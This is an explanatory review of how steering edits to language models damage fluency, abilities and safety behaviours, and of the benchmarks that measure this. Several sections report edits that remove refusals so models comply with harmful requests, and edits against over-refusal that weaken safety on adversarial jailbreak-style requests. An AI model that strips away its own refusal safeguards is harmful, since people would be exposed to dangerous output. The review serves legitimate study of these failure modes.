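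A simple remedy is to also report a measure of repetition, such as distinct-2, which is the number of different adjacent word pairs in a text divided by the total number of pairs. The 50 repetitions of "contentment" contain 49 pairs, all the same, so their score is 1/49, or about 0.02.

Perplexity is more useful when researchers also read the output. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane and compares a fixed plane with one that depends on the current activations. Perplexity stayed low at every angle with the fixed plane, but it was higher and fluctuated with the other, and the model often wrote gibberish. The paper also reports how much perplexity changes between neighbouring angles, which shows whether a small error in the angle could ruin the output.

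Published figures can also be better than a typical user would get. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which edits the tense and aspect of verbs, searched over many edit strengths and reports results for the best setups. Perplexity rose only slightly in 8 of these 14 setups on Llama-3-8B and 11 of 14 on Qwen-2-7B.

### What different ability tests detect

A model can predict text well and still fail at tasks that need knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The common tests of such abilities are sensitive to different kinds of damage:

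| Test | What the model has to do | Damage the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, scored from answer probabilities | rank the answer options in a single step | errors that build up over a long answer |
| MMLU with written reasoning | reason in writing, then mark an answer | whether a wrong score reflects lost knowledge or an unfinished answer |
| MATH | solve a problem and give the exact result | errors about facts, or a change of tone |
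| IFEval | follow instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length | false statements |
| Judged fluency | write natural, grammatical text | false or irrelevant content |

Tests with long answers tend to be more sensitive because errors accumulate. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time, it solves the problem about 90% of the time. If an edit reduces the reliability of each step to 95%, the success rate falls to about 60%. On multiple-choice questions scored in a single step, the same edit would lower accuracy by only four points.

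The measured side effects also depend on which subject is tested. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) steers models to judge arguments by their logical form and ignore whether the content is believable. Fluency, measured by perplexity, held up well at moderate steering strengths of about 0.4 to 0.6 and degraded significantly at 0.8 and above. As steering suppressed content, accuracy on factual questions fell sharply while accuracy on formal logic was often more stable, so a test of logic alone would have missed most of the damage.

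*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. A user describes a behaviour, and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the SAE latents that distinguish them and chooses new values for those latents. The researchers used it to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being humorous or concise, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the requested behaviour.

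| Model | Accuracy | Coherence | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, unedited | 64.1% | 4.57 | 2.78 |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 | 3.34 |
| Llama 70B, unedited | 85.5% | 4.95 | 3.09 |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 | 3.57 |

These are large losses for a modest gain in the behaviour. The paper's abstract gives slightly larger drops in accuracy (from 66% and 87%) because its baseline is models given the request in their prompt, which did slightly better than the unedited ones.

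The damage varied greatly between behaviours. On the 8B model, steering for conciseness left accuracy at 60.8%. With 171 questions, the standard error is nearly 4 points, so the loss may not be real. Steering for humour reduced accuracy to 32.2%, and steering for an educational style reduced it to 24.7%, about what random guessing among four options would give. But the model probably wasn't guessing, because Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, and answers without the tag were often incoherent. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from answers that never reached a conclusion, and reporting their share separately would have made this clear.

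Sprejer and colleagues also found that more coherent answers were more often correct, and they conclude that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. But the correlation was only about 0.3, so coherence explains roughly 9% of the variation in correctness. The missing tags could account for some of that. They also tested only the tool's default strength, and a weaker setting might have had a better balance of benefit and harm.

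### Fluent summaries with invented facts

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries written by 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The source texts were chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Summary quality dropped substantially in all the models at steering strengths above 2 in either direction.

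Steering has been reported to damage a model's output in two stages. At lower strengths, the model invents facts that suit the edit. For example, a model steered towards positive sentiment sometimes added happy events that were not in the source article. At higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the concept. A fluency score can detect the repetition, but invented events may be fluent, so detecting them requires comparing the output with the article.

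As a check on their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had another language model grade 250 summaries at each strength of what appears to be the readability edit:

| Edit strength | Faithful to the source | Fluency | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Here fluency fell faster than faithfulness, which doesn't fit the two stages well. Braun and colleagues say that readability edits cause less invented content than sentiment edits, so the same table for sentiment edits might look different.

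The intended change can look like damage on some of their other measures. Prompts for a positive or negative summary slightly reduced its similarity to reference summaries written by people, probably because the references are neutral in tone. Output perplexity changed when prompts asked for simpler or more complex language, even though the measures of repetition stayed stable. An evaluator who steers for style should therefore expect some change in perplexity even if the edit does no harm.

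Larger models still wrote coherent and faithful summaries at edit strengths that badly damaged the summaries of smaller models. Skipping the edit on tokens where the activations already showed enough of the concept also reduced the damage, but it weakened the intended effect, much as the conditional edits did in image classifiers.

### SteerScope: many methods on the same tests

The studies above use different models, concepts and edit strengths, so their results don't show which editing method does the least harm. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced SteerScope, which compares 23 methods on the same 15 metrics. Of these methods, 19 edit activations, two use prompts and two change the model's weights. The tests use two small chat models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it.

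The 500 target concepts come from a list of SAE latents. For efficacy, GPT-4o-mini rates from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven metrics cover side effects:

- **Text quality:** judged fluency, and whether the answer is relevant to the instruction.
- **Abilities:** MMLU, MATH, IFEval and SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.
- **Safety and reliability:** five measures of refusals, social bias and truthfulness, which belong to the next section.

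The remaining three metrics measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data a method needs and how much the choice of that data matters. The 15 metrics do not include perplexity.

To combine the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the metric's range and take the average:

$$\text{composite} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j^{\text{unedited}} - x_j^{\text{edited}}}{s_j}$$

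Here $x_j$ is the average score on metric $j$, and $s_j$ is 2 for the two judged scores and 1 for the rest. The subtraction is reversed for metrics where lower is better. A fall in fluency from 1.9 to 1.5 counts as a loss of 0.2, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 70% to 64% counts as a loss of 0.06. A gain on one metric can cancel a loss on another.

No method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly than the prompting baseline without a larger composite side effect. In that baseline, another language model writes a short prompt for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest editing methods, learns a direction for each layer and adjusts the edit strength at every token. It raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

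A-PSR did more damage than prompting but expressed the concepts more strongly, so a user who needs strong expression may accept the extra damage. Across methods with an adjustable strength, stronger effects generally came with more damage. Methods that learn their edits by training usually had a better trade-off between effect and damage than those that compute a direction without training.

Part of this trade-off follows from the task. The test instructions are unrelated to the target concept, so an answer that brings in the concept is likely to be less relevant to the instruction. The edit was also trained to produce some loss of relevance, because the model that wrote the training examples had to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent".

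Relevance and fluency account for only a small part of A-PSR's composite. On a subset of 50 concepts, A-PSR lost 0.48 points of relevance and 0.07 of fluency on the 2B model, and 0.20 and 0.10 on the 9B model. If the other concepts are similar, relevance and fluency make up about a quarter of the composite on the smaller model and about a tenth on the larger one. The rest comes from the ability and safety tests. AxBench, an earlier benchmark, would miss those effects because it checks only relevance and fluency for side effects.

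Yang and colleagues also tested whether the main result depends on giving the eleven metrics equal weight. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked each time whether any other method, at any strength, beat the prompting baseline on both concept expression and side effects. When all combinations of weights were equally likely, no other method beat the baseline in 99.83% of draws on the 2B model and 99.92% on the 9B model. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, these figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find an edit that beats the prompt. The test varies only the weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of noise in the scores or of the choice of metrics.

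The judged scores cover at most 128 tokens per answer, so they miss damage that appears later. In an earlier study, ratings from the same kind of judge had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings, about as high as the agreement between people (0.57). A judge can hardly do better than that, but small differences in fluency between methods may still not be meaningful.

### Losses in other languages and gains at low strength

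Yang and colleagues chose each method's strength on English instructions and then tested it, unchanged, in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the 2B model on 50 concepts. All the values are changes from the unedited model in the same language, on the scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain (English / others) | Relevance loss (English / others) | Fluency loss (English / others) |
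|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting baseline | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 |
| DiffMean | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

HyperSteer uses a second network to generate the edit from a description of the concept, and DiffMean adds the difference between average activations. Both worked as well in the other languages as in English, but damaged relevance and fluency at least twice as much in those languages. Of the 13 methods with a substantial effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages and 9 lost more fluency. On the 9B model, 14 of 15 lost more relevance and 10 lost more fluency. An edit strength that is acceptable in English may be too high in other languages. Testing lower strengths in each language would show whether this explains the greater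 losses.

At low strengths, some edits improved scores on abilities they were not meant to affect. To test whether any small disturbance helps a little, Yang and colleagues reversed the directions and measured MMLU accuracy again. Some of the gains disappeared and others turned into losses, which suggests that the concept and the ability share part of a direction in the activations. The losses are stronger evidence, because a gain that disappears could have been chance. They ran this check only with MMLU and only on the 2B model.

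### A loss that MMLU did not show

The benchmarks so far test abilities that many models share, so they may reveal little about what a particular model learned recently. For example, in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, each in 20 question-and-answer versions. Accuracy on new wordings of the questions rose from about 6% to 93%. But the model also became more likely to make things up, perhaps because it had learned to state things it was uncertain about.

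The researchers tried to reverse this with steering. At the strength that brought invented answers back to their original level, accuracy on the new facts fell from 93% to 37%. MMLU accuracy also fell substantially, so in this case a general benchmark would have shown the damage. The researchers don't report whether the model gave wrong answers or declined to answer. An edit against making things up could plausibly cause either, and a user might prefer a model that declines.

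Preventative steering applies the edit during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. It brought invented answers back to their original level and left MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, but accuracy on the new facts taught in fine-tuning was 79%, 14 points lower than after ordinary fine-tuning. MMLU could not have detected this gap, because its questions date from 2020 and the facts are from after 2023. Evaluators therefore need to test an edited model on what it was specifically trained to do.

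## Which other behaviours change, including safety behaviours?

After an edit, a model can write fluently and score well on benchmarks but still refuse, flatter or stereotype more than before. Benchmarks such as MMLU consist of questions with one right answer, so they rarely measure these behaviours. For example, a chatbot's empty praise for a weak business plan can be as fluent as honest criticism. An edit that makes the chatbot praise the plan instead of criticising it may leave perplexity and MMLU accuracy almost unchanged, so evaluators have to test such behaviours directly.

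### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early study of this kind, steered the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE latents related to social bias and political ideology, using edit strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 latents, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply outside that range. Results on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, were similar.

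Within this range, the edits still changed behaviours they weren't aimed at. One latent was active in text about gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score on BBQ, a set of questions that test for stereotyping, by 10%, but also its age bias score by 13%. Another latent, for anti-abortion views, raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a latent for immigration itself changed that share by only 3.9 points. The researchers point out that they labelled each latent by the texts that activate it, and this label may not describe what happens when someone raises the latent's strength.

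Some of the broad effects were beneficial. A latent for considering multiple perspectives tended to lower bias in all nine BBQ categories without reducing BBQ accuracy. But the study covered only 29 latents out of millions, and its estimates were noisy because they came from only ten sampled answers per question.

### SteeringSafety: steer one behaviour, measure the rest

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, built a benchmark for such effects, and its latest version appeared at the ICML conference in 2026. It covers nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. The researchers steer five of the areas:

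- refusal of harmful requests
- hallucination that conflicts with a supplied text
- hallucination of facts without any supplied text
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with toxic statements about a group
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes to answer a question

The main experiments measure only the other four areas: social behaviours, epistemic integrity, normative judgment and reasoning. Social behaviours include flattery, favouring a brand, posing as a human and prolonging a chat. Epistemic integrity covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts a user's opinion when rephrasing it. Normative judgment covers simple moral dilemmas and political opinions.

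The refusal edits make the model comply with harmful requests. Siu and colleagues chose to weaken refusal because the methods were mostly developed for that, and because strengthening it tends to make a model refuse everything. They therefore measured what else changes when someone removes a safeguard, not what an edit that strengthens refusal would do.

Entanglement, their measure of side effects, is the root mean square of the changes on the $n$ datasets outside the steered area:

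$$E = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\big(y'_d - y_d\big)^2}$$

Here $y_d$ and $y'_d$ are the scores on dataset $d$ before and after the edit. If one score falls by 12 points, another rises by 5 and two stay the same, entanglement is $\sqrt{(144 + 25)/4} = 6.5$ points. Squaring removes the signs, so the formula counts improvements as well as damage. The latest version also splits $E^2$ into harmful and beneficial parts. In this example, the harmful share is $144/169$, or 85%.

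The main experiments tested five editing methods on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. DIM projects out the difference between average activations. ACE uses the same kind of direction but sets the activation's component along it to an average value instead of zero, much as P-ClArC does in image classifiers. CAA, PCA and LAT each add a direction. CAA computes it from averages, while PCA and LAT use the main axis of variation. In the standard setting, the researchers discarded any edit with an average KL divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions.

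The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined across methods and models, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political opinions, where neither direction counts as harmful.

| Area that changed | Refusal removed | Hallucination reduced | Bias reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Normative judgment | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
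| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Social behaviours and normative judgment changed several times as much as reasoning, which hardly changed. All of these edits had passed the divergence check, which covers only the next token after an ordinary instruction. An evaluator who relied on that check and a reasoning benchmark would have missed most of the side effects.

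The reasoning result is weaker than it looks because the models answered these multiple-choice questions with a single token, so errors that build up over a long answer couldn't appear. An extra test with long documents also found little change, but the unedited Llama model scored only 26% on it, about the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly have shown a drop in accuracy for that model.

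The columns aren't directly comparable either, because more effective edits tend to have larger side effects. ACE and DIM closed more than half of the gap to complete removal of refusals in most models, while the bias edits closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. Some of the smaller values may also be partly noise. Each social behaviour has only about 110 test prompts, so an edit that flipped a tenth of the answers at random would typically shift the score by 3 points. These random changes would be harmful about half the time, so the 99% for removing refusals is clearly not due to chance.

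Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio can make a weak edit look strong. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the edit closes, while entanglement is measured in points. An edit that raises a score from 90% to 92% closes 20% of the gap. If its entanglement is 2.5 points, it gets a high ratio of 8, even though the side effects are larger than the 2-point gain. LAT's ratio for reducing bias was above 7 in two of the models, despite its small absolute effect.

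### The same edit affects different models differently

Some individual changes were much larger than these averages. Social behaviours worsened by up to 76%, and removing refusals lowered scores on moral dilemmas by up to 26%. The damage depended heavily on the model. Removing refusals made Llama-3.1-8B far more biased and less accurate on moral questions, while Qwen-2.5-7B hardly changed on either measure.

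Steering models to hallucinate less shifted their political opinions by up to 28% to the left in some cases and up to 25% to the right in others. Under the standard setting, the steered Llama models gave no valid answer to 67% of the political questions, so Siu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two options instead. This avoids counting a failure to answer as a change of opinion, but the shifts are hard to interpret because users may seldom see them in the models' text.

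Conditional edits, which run only when the prompt resembles the target, caused less entanglement than edits that run on every prompt, when neither version had to pass the divergence check. They were no less effective for refusal, but worked less well for bias because the bias prompts resembled ordinary instructions and the edit often ran when it shouldn't have. In Llama-3.1-8B, even a conditional edit against hallucination made the model more biased and more likely to comply with harmful requests.

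### Three kinds of specificity

Siu and colleagues test each behaviour with one kind of prompt. Goyal and Daumé, whose paper appeared at the EACL conference in 2026, also ask whether a behaviour survives when the prompts become harder. They distinguish three kinds of specificity:

- **General specificity:** the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities.
- **Control specificity:** the edit preserves behaviours that are closely related to the target but should stay the same.
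- **Robust specificity:** the edit preserves those related behaviours even on unusual or adversarial inputs.

Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks reviewed, eight checked general specificity, two checked control specificity at least partially, and none tested robust specificity.

Their main example is steering against over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. For the robustness test, the researchers added adversarial text, meant to get around a model's refusals, to harmful requests. They tested five editing methods on four chat models. These are the results, in percent before and after the edit, for the method that adds the difference between average activations:

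| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safe on harmful requests | Safe on adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84 → 92 | 55 → 48 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 7B | 84 → 94 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3B | 68 → 100 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2B | 63 → 81 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

The edits worked, and most models kept their general abilities and ordinary refusals. But safety on adversarial requests fell by 5 to 30 percentage points for every combination of method and model. The paper's text gives the drop for Llama 8B as a relative 35% to 55%, which is 19 to 30 percentage points from a starting value of 55%.

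General ability may have declined somewhat more than Goyal and Daumé conclude. They did not find the 7-point MMLU loss in Llama 8B statistically significant, but with 500 test questions they could easily have missed a real loss of a few points.

Goyal and Daumé chose each edit strength to maximise the gap between how often the model answered harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones, which favoured settings that kept ordinary refusals intact. They did not use adversarial requests to choose the strength, so ordinary refusals had an advantage in this test. Judging an edit with the probe that made it has the same problem. Choosing the strength with adversarial prompts as well might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that the improvement may not carry over to new attacks.

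A ceiling effect could also explain part of the difference. Llama 8B was safe on 97% of ordinary harmful requests but only 55% of adversarial ones, so most ordinary requests were probably far from the point where it would comply, while many adversarial ones were probably close to it. If an edit reduced the log-odds of a safe answer by 1 in both cases, safety would fall from 97% to 92% and from 55% to 31%, which is fairly close to the measured drops. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma became slightly safer on ordinary harmful requests and much less safe on adversarial ones.

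Goyal and Daumé suggest another cause. In plots of the two main axes of variation, the activations for adversarial requests lie close to those for harmless requests, so a push towards answering harmless requests may also affect adversarial ones. The two axes show only part of the variation in the activations, but the explanation fits the results for Gemma.

In the second example, the researchers steered models to follow a supplied text when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. The models mostly remained accurate when they were given no text. But when the text was on a related topic and didn't contain the answer, such as a sentence about the 1996 basketball champions for a question about 1994, accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points. In Qwen 7B it fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the method. The edit apparently made the models rely on any supplied text, whether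 or not it was relevant.

### Suppressing the wrong outputs

A change in the right direction doesn't show that an edit is working as intended. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, ICML workshop, 2025) tested steering meant to reduce social bias in pretrained models and in models with further fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes. Aggregate scores hid this difference.

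If an edit suppresses 30 outputs, the total is the same whether 25 are stereotyped and 5 unrelated, or 5 are stereotyped and 25 unrelated. Evaluators therefore need to count the two groups separately.

Raedler and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, which makes unrelated behaviours overlap more. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) also attributes unintended effects of steering to subspaces that several behaviours share. Whatever the cause, an edit that works on a pretrained model needs retesting after fine-tuning.

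### When the judge makes mistakes

No simple rule can tell whether an answer is flattering, so many of these studies use another language model as a judge. Suppose the judge catches a share $s$ of the flattering answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others. If the true share of flattering answers is $r$, the judge reports

$$m = f + (s - f)\,r$$

If the judge flags 90% of flattering responses ($s = 0.9$) and wrongly flags 10% of the others ($f = 0.1$), a rise in flattery from 10% to 30% appears as a rise from 18% to 34%. The judge understates the change as long as these rates are the same before and after the edit.

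The greater danger is that the edit changes how often the judge is wrong. Suppose the edited model writes more warmly without flattering more, and the warmth raises $f$ to 0.2. The reported share then goes from 18% to 27%, although the true share is still 10%. Luikham's judge, for instance, was more generous to poorly written answers than a person was. People should therefore check samples of both edited and unedited answers, and estimate $s$ and $f$ separately for each.

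Siu and colleagues checked 100 answers on each of two datasets and report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.92 for compliance with harmful requests and 0.86 for factual accuracy. For the social behaviours, they rely on an average of 0.71 from the paper that introduced those tests, and that paper did not use these steered models. The largest side effects in *SteeringSafety* therefore come from its least reliable measurements, and Siu and colleagues advise treating them as trends rather than precise values.

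The limit on answer length could also affect the results. The models wrote at most 64 tokens, so an answer that started to comply but would have declined later could count as compliance. Goyal and Daumé use two measures of safety, a model that detects harmful content and a check for refusal phrases, so that they rely less on either one. The two can disagree, since a garbled answer may contain neither a refusal nor harmful content.

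### Behaviours that nobody thought to test

A benchmark can only detect changes in the behaviours it measures. Ong and colleagues track 67 behaviours, far more than SteerScope, but an edit could still change a behaviour that neither measures.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) searches for differences without a fixed list of behaviours to test. The original and the changed model answer the same groups of related prompts. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ. A judge then reads new answers, without knowing which model wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. The researchers keep a description only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions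 tested.

Pope and colleagues checked the method by prompting copies of a model to take on 36 different personas, such as a particular attitude or interest. The search found the right persona in every run, even from prompts about other personas. After a knowledge edit, it also confirmed differences in about 37 of 50 groups of prompts designed to bring out stereotypes. They have not tested it on steering, but it should work there too because it needs only the two models' answers. It can still miss a behaviour that the prompts used don't bring out.

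### Small models and larger ones

Both Siu and colleagues and Goyal and Daumé tested only open models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models. Within the Qwen family, removing refusals affected social behaviours most at all three sizes from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The best method was less consistent across sizes. For reducing hallucination, the method with the best ratio of effectiveness to entanglement was PCA in the smallest model and ACE in the other two.

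Results from prompting suggest that scale alone won't remove side effects. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) reports that language models asked to make a text harder to read also made it more formal, and that neither larger nor newer models came meaningfully closer to what users had asked for. Activation edits could behave differently, but of the studies covered here, only Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet edited a large commercial model.

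## Can the damage be predicted before the edit is used?

Evaluators can't test every behaviour that an edit might change, and testing even 67 takes a lot of computation. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 answers per model to measure how steering each behaviour changes the others. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate side effects in advance. One approach scores an edit by how far and in which direction it moves the activations, without naming any non-target concept. Another uses text from the unedited model to forecast which named behaviours will change.

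### Damage as a weighted shift

Nguyen and colleagues take the first approach. If an edit moves the activations from $z$ to $z'$, the reading along a feature direction $f$ changes by $f \cdot (z' - z)$. They square this change, so that rises and falls both count, and average it over all the non-target directions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (z' - z))^2\big] = (z' - z)^{\top}\, \Sigma\, (z' - z), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[f f^{\top}]$$

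Here $z' - z$ is the shift, written as a column of numbers, and $\top$ turns a column into a row. $\Sigma$ is a square table with one row and one column per activation. It sets the penalty for moving in each direction, which is high where many features point and low where few do.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and the target concept has the direction $(0.71, 0.71)$. There are two non-target features, A with direction $(1, 0)$ and B with direction $(0.96, -0.28)$. Averaging $ff^{\top}$ over A and B gives

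$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.96 & -0.13 \\ -0.13 & 0.04 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four of these edits raise the reading for the target by 0.71:

| Shift | Length | Change in A | Change in B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.28 | 0.04 |
| $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| $(0.14, 0.86)$ | 0.87 | 0.14 | −0.11 | 0.015 |

The first two edits are equally long, but the first has over 20 times the predicted damage because it moves straight along A and almost straight along B. The third adds the target's own direction, as ordinary steering does. It is the shortest edit with this effect on the target, but its predicted damage is about 12 times that of the last edit, which has the lowest predicted damage of any edit with the same effect.

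*FishBack* (2026) derives a general formula for this kind of ratio. For a target direction $d$ and an edit chosen as if all directions were equally damaging, the ratio is $(d^{\top}\Sigma d)(d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d)$, which is about 12 here. *FishBack* also proves that misjudging the damage matters only if the estimates are off by different factors for different directions the concept occupies. If every relevant direction is twice as damaging as assumed, the least damaging edit stays the same.

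### Estimating the costs from activations

Nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so $\Sigma$ has to be estimated. Nguyen and colleagues estimate it from activations. At each place they edit, they record activations for 100,000 tokens of web text, scale each activation $z$ to length one, and average $zz^{\top}$ to get the second-moment matrix. Another option is to use an SAE's latents as the list of features and weight each by its average squared activity, but this requires a good SAE for every edited layer and ignores the tendency of some latents to be active together.

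This works as a substitute if activations are sums of features. Writing $z = \sum_i c_i f_i$, where $c_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, we get

$$\mathbb{E}[zz^{\top}] = \sum_{i,j} \mathbb{E}[c_i c_j]\, f_i f_j^{\top}$$

The terms with $i = j$ weight each feature by its average squared activity, and the others account for features that are active together.

The substitution assumes that the most heavily used features are the most worth protecting. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 gets a ten-thousandth of the weight of an equally strong feature that is always active. Features involved in refusing dangerous requests may seldom be active on web text, so an edit could disturb them while adding little to the measured damage. An evaluator who cares about refusals could also collect activations from harmful requests, since the method works with any reference text.

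The matrix also includes the target concept, so part of the measured damage is the intended change. The calculation doesn't subtract the average activation either, so editing a direction that has the same large value on every input counts as damaging, even though that value can't be used to tell inputs apart.

*In-Distribution Steering* (2025) limits edit strength with the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. A shift therefore counts for more in directions where activations vary little, which is nearly the opposite of the weighting that Nguyen and colleagues chose. The limit is meant to keep activations in their normal range, and shifts in these directions take them out of it sooner.

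A third option is to weight each shift by its effect on the output. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of formula, but derives the weights from the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models. For a small edit, this divergence is about half the variance of the changes in the logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Directions that don't affect the next token therefore get no weight. The approximation holds only near the original activations, so it can be too high or too low for a strong edit.

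### Does a higher cost mean lower accuracy?

Nguyen and colleagues tested their measure on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using six benchmarks shortened to 100 questions each. They steered the model at different strengths and plotted its accuracy against the measure's average value for the edits. The correlation was below −0.9 on every benchmark, and they conclude that the measure reliably predicts a loss of performance.

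But the points on each plot differ mainly in edit strength. When an edit adds $\alpha v$ to the activations of one layer, its predicted damage is $\alpha^2\, v^{\top}\Sigma v$, so doubling the strength $\alpha$ quadruples the prediction for any $\Sigma$. Since stronger edits also tend to lower accuracy, even a measure that ignored direction could correlate strongly with accuracy. A better test would compare edits of equal length in many directions and check whether those with higher predicted damage do more harm.

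The correlation also fits a different explanation. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the decline in abilities to edits pushing activations away from the region they normally occupy, with stronger edits pushing them further. If so, a shift in a rarely used direction could be especially harmful, even though a measure based on the second-moment matrix gives it a low score.

### COAST and its near-tie with a simpler method

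Nguyen and colleagues also use the measure to design edits. Their method, COAST, keeps an activation's length fixed and sets its cosine similarity with the target direction (the cosine of the angle between them) to a chosen value. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it searches for the one with the lowest value of the measure.

If every direction were equally costly, the answer would be to rotate the activations straight towards or away from the target direction. This simpler method is called Slerp. COAST starts from Slerp's answer and moves towards lower cost. Comparing the two therefore shows how much the weighting adds. The experiments steered four chat models to comply with harmful requests. These are averages over all edit strengths, in percent, with Slerp first and COAST second:

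| Model | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Accuracy on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7 / 54.8 | 60.1 / 60.4 | 60.3 / 62.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7 / 52.1 | 66.0 / 65.7 | 67.7 / 68.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3 / 19.5 | 71.9 / 72.2 | 83.4 / 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6 / 6.9 | 71.4 / 71.4 | 61.7 / 62.0 |

The overall accuracy of COAST and Slerp differs by at most about 0.3 points. COAST does slightly better on the maths problems in all four models, which may be a real benefit. The overall difference could be small because COAST took only a single step from Slerp's answer in these experiments, so the two edits may have been very similar. The result is therefore a weak test of whether the weighting helps.

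COAST had up to 20% higher accuracy than adding the target direction at the same rate of compliance. Since Slerp performed about as well as COAST, most of this advantage probably comes from what the two have in common. Both preserve the length of the activations and make smaller changes where the activations have little to do with the target direction, whereas addition makes the same change everywhere.

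### How steering one behaviour changes 67

A developer can't tell from a single damage score whether an edit will make a chatbot less cautious or just more talkative. In August 2026, Ong and colleagues therefore tried to forecast changes in specific behaviours. They first measured the actual changes in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B to check their forecasts against.

The 67 behaviours include using analogies, writing unit tests, admitting uncertainty and refusing risky requests. The researchers calculated a steering direction for each behaviour and kept it only if steering along it reliably changed that behaviour. This left 52 behaviours to steer in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, but the researchers still measured side effects on all 67.

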